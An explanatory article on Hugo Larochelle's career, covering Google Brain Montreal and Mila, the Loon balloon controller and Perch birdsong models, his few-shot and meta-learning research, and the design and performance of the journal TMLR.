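# Hugo Larochelle: Google Brain Montreal, few-shot learning, the journal TMLR and the scientific direction of Mila

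## What was Google's Montreal lab, and how was it tied to Mila?

Hugo Larochelle is a Canadian computer scientist who works on deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He earned his doctorate at the Université de Montréal under Yoshua Bengio and then, according to the conference organizer RE•WORK, spent two years in Toronto as a postdoctoral researcher under Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio and Hinton did much of the work that made deep learning practical. Larochelle later taught at the Université de Sherbrooke and co-founded Whetlab, a startup whose software helped automate data analysis. Twitter bought Whetlab in June 2015, when the company was 15 months old, according to Harvard SEAS's *Machine-learning startup Whetlab acquired by Twitter*. Larochelle joined Twitter's AI group, Cortex, and left in 2016 to open a lab for Google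 in Montreal. He led research there for almost nine years, and in September 2025 became scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

### The founding and the grant

In 2016 Mila was still called the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. It was an academic lab, mostly at the Université de Montréal, with members at McGill University and links to two other Montreal schools. Today it is a non-profit and one of three institutes that the Canadian government supports under its national AI strategy. It has close to 2,000 researchers and professionals, according to Mila's profile of its director, *Hugo Larochelle*. Google Brain was Google's deep learning group, headquartered in Mountain View, California. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owned DeepMind, which it ran as a separate lab.

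On November 21, 2016, Google announced that it would open a research group in its Montreal office, led by Larochelle and linked to the Brain team in California. In the same post it promised Mila C$4.5 million over three years, then worth US$3.375 million. Vanian (2016), in *Google Adds More Brainpower to Artificial Intelligence Research Unit in Canada*, reported the grant in Fortune as "$4.5 million" without specifying the currency, so any of the magazine's mostly American readers who took the figure for US dollars would have overestimated the grant by a third.

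Google gave the money as research awards to named professors. It renewed Bengio's award and gave new ones to seven of his colleagues: Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, both of McGill, along with Laurent Charlin, Aaron Courville, Simon Lacoste-Julien, Christopher Pal and Pascal Vincent. Mila put the total at about C$1.5 million a year. Vanian reported a much larger federal grant of $213 million to Montreal universities and labs that September, although Mila was only one of the groups with a claim on it.

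Bengio accepted the grant but turned down a job. He told VentureBeat that the grant was the group's largest from a private company. IBM, Samsung and Intel had also contributed. He said he wanted to stay independent and added, "I don't need to get the millions, I'm fine." He cared more about what his work could do for science and the next generation of researchers.

That refusal partly explains why Google had a lab in Montreal. Larochelle told Radio Canada International in 2017 that Bengio had been adamant about staying in the city and out of industry. As a result, Bengio's lab had grown to as many as 200 people, and with that much talent in one place, it made sense for Google to come to them.

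### People who worked for both

In practice, the lab was tied to Mila largely through people with two affiliations. Larochelle was an adjunct professor at the Université de Montréal while he ran the Google lab. Marc Bellemare, who led the lab's reinforcement learning team from 2017 to 2023, also holds a publicly funded research chair at Mila, according to Inovia's *Marc Bellemare, PhD biography*. Guillaume Lajoie, a Université de Montréal professor and core member of Mila, is also a visiting researcher at Google, according to Mila's profile *Guillaume Lajoie*.

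Some Mila students worked with Google through their supervisors. Vincent Quirion's personal web page describes a master's degree at Mila under Ioannis Mitliagkas, a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. Quirion's research with the company was on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. It led to a paper that went to a conference in September 2025.

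The lab also hired people trained in Montreal. Nicolas Le Roux finished a doctorate with Bengio in 2008 and worked in Cambridge and Paris. According to a biography at Microsoft, he built and led an optimization group at Google Brain Montreal from 2017 to 2021. Mila's website lists Vincent Dumoulin and Bart van Merriënboer, who both worked on the birdsong project described below, as alumni. According to the bibliography dblp, Dumoulin, Larochelle, Bellemare and 12 others co-wrote a 2020 paper proposing the cooperative card game Hanabi as a test for AI.

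Another of them was Shibl Mourad, who by then ran engineering at a second Alphabet lab in the city. That October, Google DeepMind (2017) had announced that Doina Precup, one of the seven professors with new Google awards, would head a DeepMind lab in Montreal and keep her post at McGill. DeepMind also planned to fund AI research at McGill and sponsor doctoral students there.

Mila called Larochelle's return from the United States "a great example of reverse brain-drain", and Le Roux's return from Paris fits the same description. In 2017, Larochelle said that doctoral students in Montreal could now go into industrial research without leaving the city, an option he had not had. He still held that view in 2025, when he told Hemmadi (2025), in *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't*, that the labs of Google, Meta and others had brought researchers to Montreal or kept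 them there, and that some had then moved to local companies. Bellemare, for example, left to co-found Reliant AI, a Montreal firm that works on AI for the pharmaceutical industry. These examples come from people with a stake in the labs, and nobody has counted how many researchers would have left Montreal without them.

The opposing worry is that a company that offers grants and jobs gains a say in what a publicly supported institute studies. In its report on the 2016 grant, 9to5Google predicted that small players and universities would have a harder time. In its announcement, Google named one field that the money would help, systems that understand and generate natural language, which was of clear commercial interest to a search company. Within a year of the grant, two of the seven newly funded professors were running corporate labs in Montreal, Precup for DeepMind and Pineau for Facebook.

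None of this is evidence that Google steered Mila's research. Neither VentureBeat nor Vanian reported any conditions on the grant, and direct criticism of Google's influence on Mila is hard to find. The concern about dependence is better supported, since a university group that builds its work around an open corporate partner is vulnerable if the partner becomes less open, as Larochelle says Google later did.

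### Steering balloons

Loon was an Alphabet company that flew balloons in the stratosphere to bring internet access to places that lacked it. Each balloon had solar panels, a battery and a pump that changed the weight of the air it carried to make it rise or sink. It couldn't propel itself sideways, so to travel it had to find an altitude where the wind blew in a useful direction. Its basic task, called station-keeping, was to stay within 50 kilometers of a fixed point on the ground.

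*The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) explains why this is hard. The controller knows the true wind only at the balloon's own altitude and has to rely on forecasts for other altitudes. Sometimes no altitude has a good wind, and the balloon must zigzag toward its station like a sailboat tacking. At night the pump runs on the battery, so a balloon that uses too much power in the evening can barely maneuver before dawn.

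Loon already had a controller, StationSeeker, which its engineers had tuned by hand over many years. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes how Salvatore Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, wanted to see whether a machine could learn a replacement and took the problem to Bellemare's team in Montreal. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In this case, the reward halved for every 100 kilometers the balloon strayed. The team used distributional Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the whole spread of possible rewards for each available action, not only the average. They trained the controller in Loon's simulator over tens of millions of simulated flight hours. They also added random noise to the wind data to expose the controller to a range of possible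 conditions, Axios reported in *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020). Nearly all the heavy computation happened before takeoff. In flight, the controller chose each action with a single pass through the network, inside a separate layer of safety checks.

Controllers that do well in simulation often fail outside it. In July 2019 the team flew one balloon with a learned controller over Peru and another nearby with StationSeeker. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. Candido acknowledged that a result from a single pair of balloons could be luck, so the team ran a longer test with a group of balloons over the equatorial Pacific, lasting 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours. The learned controller kept them in range for about 7 percent more of the time and cut power use by about 4 watts. StationSeeker tended to fly fast toward the center,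 overshoot and turn back, while the learned controller saved energy by drifting near the edge of the circle. The gain in accuracy was modest, but StationSeeker was known to perform very well at that location, and the power saved on steering could run the internet equipment. Loon put the learned controller into regular service.

*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, Nature, 2020) describes the learned controller. Larochelle is not among the paper's eight authors, but he ran the lab in which Bellemare's team worked, and Greaves and Castro thank him together with the rest of the Montreal Brain team. Loon shut down in 2021, so the controller was used only briefly. In February 2022 Google released an open simulator of the problem that included both the learned controller and StationSeeker, so that other researchers could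 try to outperform them.

### Recognizing birdsong

Ecologists leave microphones in forests and on reefs for months and come back with more sound than anyone can listen to. Software can search it, but training a recognizer for a particular species usually takes many labeled recordings, and for rare animals few exist. Perch, a neural network Google first released in 2023, largely avoids this problem. In learning to tell the world's birds apart by their calls, it also learned to turn any five-second clip into an "embedding", a list of numbers that is similar for similar sounds.

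The Perch paper that carries Larochelle's name is about how to use those embeddings. Dumoulin, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *The Search for Squawk*, describe a procedure they call agile modeling:

1. The software computes an embedding for every clip in a collection, once.
2. An ecologist supplies a single example of the sound of interest, and the software retrieves the clips nearest to it. A personal computer can search about 1,500 hours of audio per second.
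3. The ecologist marks which results are right, and a simple classifier trains on those marks, usually in less than a minute.
4. The classifier scores the whole collection and offers new clips to check, and the cycle repeats.

The loop is fast because the network never changes. If it did, each round would require processing all the audio again, which can take days for a large collection. Dumoulin and colleagues report that the whole process produces a new classifier in under an hour. They tried it on young honeycreepers in Hawaii, on unidentified fish sounds from Indonesian coral reefs, and on three birds of Christmas Island for which public archives held almost no recordings. In all three cases they judged the classifiers good enough for the ecologists' purposes.

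In Hawaii, a detector for juvenile honeycreeper calls could help biologists judge whether mosquito control is working. Mosquitoes carry avian malaria, which kills young honeycreepers in the greatest numbers, so more juvenile calls would suggest that it is. Google DeepMind's *How AI is helping advance the science of bioacoustics* (2025) reports that Perch let biologists at the University of Hawaiʻi find honeycreeper sounds nearly 50 times faster than their usual methods. Patrick Hart, who heads that group, told UH Hilo (2026) that the lab had reached the point he was dreaming of a decade ago. Hart also co-authored the agile modeling paper, so his praise is not an outside evaluation.

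Google released a second version, Perch 2.0, in August 2025. In *Perch 2.0*, van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) describe training it to recognize almost 14,600 species from about 1.5 million recordings. Nearly nine-tenths of the recordings were of birds, and the rest were mostly of frogs, insects, mammals and general noises. The researchers also trained it to predict which recording a clip came from and to separate several recordings mixed into one. They found that making the task harder generally improved the embeddings.

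On BirdSet, a set of bird recordings from the Americas, Perch 2.0 scored 0.908 and the first Perch scored 0.839. This score measures how reliably a model ranks clips that contain a species above clips that do not, and chance is 0.5. On BEANS, which covers many kinds of animals, average precision at detecting sounds rose from 0.353 with the first Perch to 0.502 with Perch 2.0. Part of that gain came from a better classifier on top of the embeddings; with the old kind of classifier, Perch 2.0 scored 0.415. A rival model, Bird-MAE, did slightly better on another BirdSet measure, but it had extra training on the benchmark's own data and Perch 2.0 did not.

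Perch 2.0 was trained on almost no recordings of marine animals, yet Burns, Harrell and colleagues (2025), in *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks*, found that it beat the alternatives on most underwater tasks when only a few labeled examples were available. Van Merriënboer and colleagues suspect that telling closely related birds apart forces a network to learn very fine detail that is also useful for other tasks. They have some evidence for this, since the embeddings transferred less well when they trained with coarser labels.

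Larochelle is not an author of the Perch 2.0 paper. Perch was also not purely a Montreal project, since several authors belonged to Google Research, a different part of the company, and the papers do not say which city anyone worked in. The evidence for Montreal's involvement is the two Mila alumni and a report by Hemmadi (2025), *Mila picks former Google Brain Montreal head as new scientific director*, that Larochelle's team had in recent years turned to environmental uses of AI, including detecting birds by their calls and estimating the output of rooftop solar panels.

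### The merger and Larochelle's departure

In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, and Larochelle continued to lead the former Brain team's research in Montreal. He told Hemmadi in November 2025 that Google had gradually grown more resistant to publishing its research and collaborating with academics, which he called an understandable result of commercial competition in AI. But he cared about open scientific exchange and had by then co-founded a free journal with public peer review. He left for Mila partly because of the "misalignment" between that commitment and Google's direction. He made no complaint about safety at Google in that interview. Google still shared some research, and a month before he took up his new post it published the Perch 2.0 paper and released the birdsong model for free. This would fit a policy of restricting mainly research with commercial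 value, though Larochelle did not say so.

No available source names Larochelle's successor as director of the researchers he brought together in Montreal. Mila's undated profile *Doina Precup* says that she heads Google DeepMind's Montreal office, but it used the same words before Larochelle left, so it cannot show that she took over his role. The Gairdner Foundation's *Doina Precup* calls her a research director at the company and a co-founder of its Montreal team. The two may have led separate groups since the merger. Google reshuffled the division's leadership in August 2026, and Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the division's chief technology officer, would become its senior vice president.

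## What did Larochelle contribute to machine learning from few examples?

A person can usually recognize an unfamiliar animal after seeing one picture of it. Neural networks have traditionally needed far more pictures. Ordinary training starts with random values for the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and adjusts them in many small steps, often using hundreds or thousands of labeled pictures of each class. With only one or five pictures, the network tends to memorize them and do badly on new ones. Labeling takes time and money, and few pictures exist of some classes, such as the rare birds of Christmas Island.

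Few-shot learning aims to teach a system a new task from a handful of examples, usually by drawing on what it has learned from other tasks. Larochelle has worked on this since at least 2006. In *Thoughts on Progress Made and Challenges Ahead in Few-Shot Learning* (2018), he recalled that earlier researchers had relied largely on hand-designed features and algorithms. He hoped to learn both from data.

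### Descriptions instead of examples

Larochelle, Bengio and Courville (2006), in *Generalizing to a zero-data task*, asked how a model could handle the extreme case, a task they defined as one "for which no training data are available". Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008) developed the idea into a conference paper, *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*.

Their answer was to give the model a description of the task. An ordinary linear classifier learns a separate set of weights for each class from that class's examples. A zero-data classifier can instead learn a rule that turns a description into weights. It learns the rule from classes that have both descriptions and examples, then applies it to a class that has only a description. Facebook's *What is zero shot learning* gives the example of a flamingo. A system that has learned from other birds what "pink" and "long-legged" look like could,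 in principle, recognize a flamingo without having seen one.

The 2008 paper tested the idea on two character recognition problems and a ranking problem from drug discovery. The method suits drug discovery because a chemist may know a lot about a new biological target before anyone has tested a compound on it.

Mila credits this paper with introducing what is now called zero-shot learning, and Facebook also traces the idea to Montreal in 2008. The credit should probably be shared. Wikipedia's article *Zero-shot learning* also cites a paper on "dataless classification" from the same 2008 conference, and a 2009 paper by another group has "zero-shot learning" in its title. Larochelle and his co-authors were early to work on the problem, but their name for it did not catch on.

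### A network that trains another network

Training a model on only a few examples of each class is possible but easily goes wrong. Ravi and Larochelle (2017) used one neural network to train another in *Optimization as a Model for Few-Shot Learning*, a paper from Larochelle's time at Twitter. Their method is a form of meta-learning, in which a system practices on many small tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly.

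Each practice task is called an episode. Typically, the system receives one or five labeled pictures from each of five randomly drawn classes, then has to classify other pictures of those classes. The classes in the final test never appear in training. Larochelle said in his 2018 talk that "it's not meta-learning!" unless the evaluation includes problems the system has never seen.

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent. A loss, L, measures how wrong the network's predictions are, and the gradient, ∇L, shows how the loss would change if a weight increased slightly. Each weight θ then takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

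θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α∇L

The learning rate α sets the size of the step, and engineers usually choose it by hand.

An LSTM is a kind of neural network built for sequences, such as text. It has a memory, the cell state c, which it updates like this:

c(t) = f·c(t−1) + i·c̃(t)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate i sets how much of the new content, the candidate c̃, to add.

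Ravi and Larochelle noticed that the second equation becomes the first if the cell state holds the other network's weights and f = 1, i = α and c̃ = −∇L. So an LSTM can carry out gradient descent. It can also update the weights differently, because it recomputes the gates f and i at every step, each from the gradient, the loss, the current weight and its own previous value.

Suppose a weight is 0.5, its gradient is 0.2 and i is 0.1. If f = 1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48, just as in gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. If f = 0.9, the new weight is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.43, because the old value also shrinks. Shrinking can help when the loss is high but the gradient is close to zero, because ordinary gradient steps would barely change the weight.

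The LSTM also learns the weights from which the classifier starts. Its own training repeats four steps:

1. Draw an episode and give the classifier the current starting weights.
2. Run the classifier on the labeled pictures and pass its loss and gradient to the LSTM, which returns new weights. Do this 12 times if there is one picture per class, or 5 times if there are five.
3. Test the classifier on the episode's other pictures.
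4. Adjust the LSTM and the starting weights to reduce the loss on that test.

Ravi and Larochelle set the gates so that the LSTM began close to ordinary gradient descent with a small learning rate, which kept early training stable. They also ignored the effect of the LSTM's own parameters on the gradients it would receive later, an approximation that avoided a very computationally demanding calculation.

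They tested the method on miniImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They used 64 for training, 16 for tuning and 20 for the final test. Each test episode had five classes, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

| Method | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an ordinary network | 28.9% | 49.8% |
| Nearest neighbor | 41.1% | 51.0% |
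| Matching Networks | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| LSTM meta-learner | 43.4% | 60.6% |

The nearest-neighbor method gives each new picture the label of the most similar labeled one. Matching Networks, a meta-learning method from 2016, also compares pictures, but it learns from episodes how to compare them. The LSTM tied with Matching Networks when given one example and clearly beat it when given five. Ravi and Larochelle used their own versions of Matching Networks and the dataset, so this comparison does not use the scores its inventors reported. Fine-tuning did worst because the network overfitted the few examples it had.

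MAML, a simpler method published the same year, overtook Ravi and Larochelle's method, scoring 48.7 percent with one example and 63.1 percent with five. It also learns the starting weights but then updates them with ordinary gradient descent. Its higher scores suggest that a good starting point mattered more than a learned way of updating the weights. Ravi and Larochelle's division of the 100 classes stayed in use longer, because other researchers adopted it for their own tests.

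### A harder benchmark

Within a few years the standard tests no longer separated good methods from mediocre ones. Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Dataset*, pointed out that most recent methods did very well on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. On miniImageNet, methods scored about the same once their networks had similar capacity. The tests were also too uniform. Episodes had a fixed number of classes and equal numbers of examples per class, and used pictures only from the training dataset. Telling dogs from chairs counted the same as telling one breed of dog from another.

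Larochelle, by then at Google's Montreal lab, devised the new benchmark with Eleni Triantafillou and Kevin Swersky. It combines ten existing datasets: ImageNet photographs, Omniglot characters, aircraft, birds, textures, quick sketches, fungi, flowers, German traffic signs, and everyday objects from MSCOCO. The traffic signs and MSCOCO objects appear only in evaluation, to test how well a system handles datasets it has never trained on. In each of the other eight, roughly 70 percent of the classes are used for training, and the rest are split between tuning and testing. The ImageNet test classes are all kinds of device, and its training classes include no devices.

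Episodes vary much more than before. For most of the datasets, an episode has 5 to 50 classes. It has up to 500 labeled examples in total, with at least one per class. Classes with more pictures in the original dataset usually get more examples, with some randomness, because the researchers wanted episodes to be as unbalanced as real problems. An Omniglot episode uses characters from a single alphabet, which makes them harder to tell apart. An ImageNet episode may cover a broad category or a narrow one.

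Triantafillou and colleagues ranked seven methods on each of the ten datasets and compared their average ranks, where 1 is best. Their new method, Proto-MAML, came first, with 1.85 after training on ImageNet alone and 1.5 after training on all eight sources. It combines MAML with Prototypical Networks, which average the examples of each class into a "prototype" and assign a new picture to the class with the nearest one. Prototypical Networks came second, with 2.65 and 2.85. Plain fine-tuning, which had done badly on miniImageNet, came third, with 2.9 and 3.6. On traffic signs it beat every other method by a wide margin, scoring about 67 percent against 49 or 52 percent for Proto-MAML, depending on the training data.

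More varied training data improved results on only some datasets. Adding the other datasets raised Proto-MAML's score from 63 to 83 percent on Omniglot and from 52 to 67 percent on sketches, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. But its score fell from 49.5 to 46.5 percent on ImageNet and from 43.7 to 41.7 percent on MSCOCO.

A second experiment was less favorable to meta-learning. The researchers trained networks in the ordinary way, without episodes, and then classified new pictures using the same procedures as the meta-learners. Training on episodes usually helped slightly when the networks learned from ImageNet alone, but when they learned from all the sources, the benefit often disappeared, and episodes sometimes made the results worse.

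Tuning also affected the rankings, and a single setting could matter more than the choice between two methods. After the paper was accepted, a colleague suggested raising MAML's learning rate from 0.01 to about 0.1. With training on ImageNet alone, this change raised MAML's Omniglot score from 39 to 56 percent.

Other researchers enlarged the benchmark. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) describes a version with 13 datasets, including handwritten digits and two collections of tiny photographs. Eight of the datasets supply training classes, and the other five are used only for testing.

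### The challenge from large pretrained networks

Transfer learning is an alternative to meta-learning in which engineers train a network on a large dataset and then fine-tune it for each new task. The two approaches had separate benchmarks, which made them hard to compare. In *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark*, Dumoulin and colleagues (2021) tested both on a modified Meta-Dataset and on VTAB, a transfer-learning benchmark that gives a system 1,000 labeled examples per task. Larochelle, who had spent years developing meta-learning, co-wrote the paper.

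The main transfer method was Big Transfer (BiT), in a version Google had trained on 300 million images. One of its competitors, SUR, trains a separate network on each of Meta-Dataset's training sources and selects which to rely on for a new task. Another, CrossTransformers, is trained on ImageNet episodes and compares images part by part.

| Test | BiT | SUR | CrossTransformers |
|---|---|---|---|
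| Meta-Dataset average | 79.4% | 71.0% | 71.6% |
| Birds | 97.1% | 75.8% | 72.9% |
| MSCOCO objects | 76.4% | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| Sketches | 71.3% | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| Omniglot characters | 76.5% | 92.8% | 84.6% |
| Traffic signs | 69.1% | 50.0% | 80.1% |
| VTAB average | 70.6% | 42.9% | 50.5% |

BiT won easily on average and was far ahead on VTAB, but it lost on characters and sketches. SUR had an advantage on those because it had been trained on other characters and sketches. CrossTransformers, trained only on ImageNet, also beat BiT on characters, though its lead on sketches is within the margin of error. On traffic signs, BiT did better when trained on ImageNet alone than on all 300 million images.

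BiT had a much larger network and far more training data than the meta-learners. When Dumoulin and colleagues shrank BiT to the size usual in few-shot research and trained it on ImageNet alone, its Meta-Dataset average fell to 68.0 percent, below both meta-learners, though it still beat them on VTAB. Large networks are harder to train on episodes because the system has to process all of an episode's examples together, and a Meta-Dataset episode can have 500. The researchers left open the possibility that meta-learning would do as well or better if someone solved that engineering problem.

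They also looked into why BiT classified birds so well. They trained a mid-sized version without any images of birds, aircraft or fungi, which made up about 3 percent of the data. Its score fell from 92.5 to 79.2 percent on birds and from 87.1 to 73.1 percent on aircraft, but hardly changed on fungi. Removing only the exact duplicates of test pictures made no difference. So a good part of BiT's success with birds came from training on images of birds. That is a good way to build a bird recognizer, but it makes the score weaker evidence that the network can learn something new from a few examples.

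### Few-shot learning now

Researchers today mostly do few-shot learning by giving examples to a large pretrained model. With a language model, the user puts a few solved cases in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. Dumoulin and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that very large language models were succeeding with few examples.

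In his 2018 talk, Larochelle described SNAIL, another group's meta-learning network, which reads a sequence of labeled examples followed by an unlabeled one and predicts the missing label. SNAIL was trained to do this on episodes. Language models have since acquired much of the same ability from predicting ordinary text, without anyone dividing the text into episodes.

Larochelle also worked on autoregressive prediction, which these models use to generate data one piece at a time, predicting each piece from those before it. Mila, his employer, says that his Neural Autoregressive Distribution Estimator (NADE) and a related model, MADE, helped popularize the use of neural networks for this, which is now standard in generative AI.

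The zero-data task looks the most modern of his few-shot ideas. The 2008 paper described an agent that would receive "a specification for a learning problem before attempting to solve it", with very few examples or none. This is close to typing instructions to a chatbot, although the resemblance doesn't prove that the paper influenced the people who built chatbots. The LSTM meta-learner has aged less well, because it learned how to update weights and prompting doesn't update them. His rule about testing on unseen problems is still sound but is now hard to follow, because a model trained on much of the internet may have already seen almost any task.

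Researchers also still train a large network once and fit something small on top of it. The birdsong software from Larochelle's time at Google works this way. A recent paper listed on his Mila profile, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, applies a similar idea to people's preferences. The system learns general features from many people, then estimates how much weight a new person gives to each. In experiments with language models, it matched or beat the alternatives, including models that adapt to a person through examples in the prompt.

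*Can LLMs Faithfully Enact Superforecaster Personas?*, another recent paper from his group, tested whether prompting could get language models to imitate people with unusually good records of predicting events. Models shown examples of these people's forecasts came closer to their numbers than models given only instructions, and wrote explanations that sounded more like theirs. The reasoning in those explanations still differed significantly, so the examples may have taught the models more about style than about how to forecast.

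Prompting was less successful in *Bringing SAM to new heights*, which is about outlining individual trees in drone photographs. The group tried the Segment Anything Model, a large pretrained vision model that users can prompt to pick out objects. Even with well-chosen prompts, it did no better than a smaller network designed for this task. Retraining the whole model on tree images was more promising, as was adding data on the height of the ground and treetops.

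## How does the journal he co-founded judge papers, and has it worked?

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the three best known, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each meet once a year. Authors submit by a deadline, and reviewers have a few weeks to decide whether the work is sound and whether it matters. In December 2021, while running Google's Montreal lab, Larochelle joined Raia Hadsell of DeepMind and Kyunghyun Cho of New York University in announcing an alternative, a free online journal called *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). It opened in March 2022 (Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle, 2022, *TMLR is now accepting submissions*).

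The founders' main complaint was that reviewing depended on taste, so TMLR puts technical correctness ahead of "subjective significance." This lets researchers publish on topics that the main venues do not yet accept but that may prove important. Conference deadlines were another problem, and they still are. After the NeurIPS 2025 acceptance decisions, some authors objected that they had no chance to answer new criticisms from senior reviewers. The organizers replied in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that giving everyone that chance would have added weeks and derailed conference planning. The established *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) has no such deadline, but it is slow and tends to receive much longer papers.

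### From submission to decision

Researchers can submit a paper to TMLR at any time of year, except during a break of about a month around the winter holidays. They remove their names, upload the paper to OpenReview, a website that hosts peer reviews, and suggest an action editor, a researcher who oversees the review and makes the decision. The action editor first checks that the paper fits the journal's scope and rules. If it does not, the editor can reject it immediately, without making it public. Otherwise the paper goes online, still without names, and the editor assigns at least three reviewers. Other researchers can volunteer to review it too.

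Reviewers have two weeks, or four if the paper runs past 12 pages. The authors see each review as it arrives, but nobody else does until all three are in, so the reviewers cannot influence one another. They give no score at this stage, which, according to TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, helps them keep an open mind. The authors then have at least two weeks to argue, answer questions and revise the paper as often as they like. After that the reviewers send their recommendations, and the action editor accepts the paper, accepts it with minor changes or rejects it. The whole process should take about nine weeks.

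Rejected papers stay online with their reviews. Their authors may submit a revised version unless they chose to put their names on the rejected paper, according to TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*.

### The two questions

The decision depends on two questions. The more important, in the words of TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, is "Are the claims made in the submission supported by accurate and convincing evidence?" If the answer is no, the authors can run more experiments or claim less. A team that tested an image classifier on one dataset and wrote that it beats its rivals in general could add more datasets or limit the claim to that one.

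Reviewers also judge whether some of TMLR's readers would "be interested in the findings", and if unsure, they should assume so. The editors deliberately avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and tell reviewers not to reject a method for failing to set a record on a benchmark. Larochelle's work on Meta-Dataset offers a reason for that rule, since a higher score can come from better tuning rather than a better method. The standard is low, but a class report that reruns a published experiment and draws no wider lesson could fail it. A systematic study of whether the same result holds up elsewhere could pass.

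In its 2027 policies, ICLR asks reviewers to judge significance as well as correctness, partly because institutions use publication as a signal when awarding jobs, tenure and grants, long before a paper's true impact can be known. Acceptance by TMLR gives institutions less information, since it means only that the claims hold up and that someone might be interested in them.

TMLR publishes papers first and marks out the best ones separately, with certifications. A Featured certification goes to papers that a leading conference would probably have chosen for a talk or spotlight. The editors-in-chief jointly award the Outstanding certification, sometimes a year or more after publication, and liken it to a conference's best paper award. According to TMLR, *A Generalist Agent* received the first one in 2023. Other certifications recognize good surveys, papers by highly rated TMLR reviewers, and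 attempts to reproduce published work.

Larochelle had already worked on reproducibility as a co-author of *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021), a report on a NeurIPS 2019 program to make it easier to get similar results from the same code and data. TMLR gave reproducibility certifications to 22 papers in 2024, up from eight in 2023.

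### Speed and selectivity

By the end of 2024 TMLR had published more than 1,735 papers, over 908 of them that year. Monthly submissions had grown from about 100 to about 150. These figures come from the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024), which Larochelle co-wrote.

TMLR accepted 51 percent of its submissions in 2024, according to its editors, or 69 percent if you leave out papers that the authors withdrew or an editor rejected without review. Those papers made up about 26 percent of submissions. NeurIPS accepted 24.5 percent of its main-track submissions in 2025, about half of even TMLR's lower rate.

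TMLR does not reject sound papers for being unimportant, so it should accept more of them, and its high acceptance rate is partly the policy working as intended. The submissions could also be weaker than the rate suggests, because authors have good reason to send TMLR the papers they expect conference reviewers to find dull. The acceptance rate does not show how well TMLR's reviewers do their assigned job of catching claims that the evidence does not support. Assessing that would take a study of how often the journal's published results hold up, and the annual report has no such figure.

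TMLR's record on speed is clearer. The median short paper took 97 days in 2024, compared with 126 at NeurIPS and more than 200 at JMLR, although the JMLR figure dates from 2021 and covers longer papers. TMLR still missed its nine-week target by about five weeks. It was also six days slower than in 2023. Cho and colleagues suspected the cause was a shortage of responsive reviewers, a frequent complaint from action editors.

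Robertson (2026) independently checked the last stage in *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, using OpenReview's timestamps for 4,865 papers. TMLR asks its action editors to decide within five weeks of the third review, unless discussion is continuing. The median wait was 45 days, hardly changed since 2023, and 82.5 percent of papers missed the target. Papers that waited longer were not much more likely to be rejected, and Robertson concluded that the extra time was pure delay. That goes a little too far, since authors can use the time to improve a paper that the journal would have accepted anyway. But authors who plan job applications around a five-week wait will usually get their decision later than they planned.

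The editors responded by more than doubling the number of action editors in 2024, to 418. They recruited people who had held similar roles at NeurIPS and had published in TMLR. They also invited the first author of every TMLR paper to become a reviewer, but the reviewer pool still shrank slightly, to 2,026, partly because they were removing reviewers who did poor work.

### The surge of 2026

AI has since made the shortage much worse. In June 2026, Jessica Hullman wrote in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* that TMLR was receiving 500 submissions every 19 days, up from 500 every 60 days or so. That is roughly 800 a month, more than five times the 2024 rate. By default, a TMLR reviewer takes on six papers a year and each paper needs three reviewers, so the 2024 pool could have handled about 340 papers a month. When the journal opened, its founders promised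 to pause submissions if they ran out of capacity, rather than overload reviewers or keep authors waiting.

TMLR has instead limited how much each author can submit. Every author gets a yearly budget, and each submission uses up an amount that depends on its number of authors, even if an editor rejects the paper without review. The formula is hard to read, as TMLR admits, but it appears to allow about two papers a year to someone who always writes alone and nine to someone who always has eight co-authors. Reviewers and action editors get double the budget, which gives prolific authors a reason to help with reviewing.

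Quotas limit the number of papers but don't address their quality. In 2024 the editors suspected AI misuse in a handful of cases but could not confirm any. They adopted a policy that lets authors use language models as tools, holds authors responsible for everything in the paper and bars them from listing AI systems as authors. Under the current acceptance criteria, a paper must also be clear to human readers, and one written by AI with little human involvement is unlikely to qualify, "at least with current AI systems".

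Journals could also use AI to screen submissions. Hullman sees little controversy in checking for plagiarism or invented citations, but warns that automated tests of scientific quality would push authors to write papers that pass the tests. TMLR would face that problem with its first question, whether the evidence supports the claims, because software can check statistical significance much more easily.

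### A route into the conferences

For many authors, TMLR's biggest drawback has been that it is not a conference. A conference paper brings an audience and a CV entry that hiring committees recognize. Some universities did not count TMLR papers until certain databases listed the journal. Scopus, one of those databases, approved it in January 2025.

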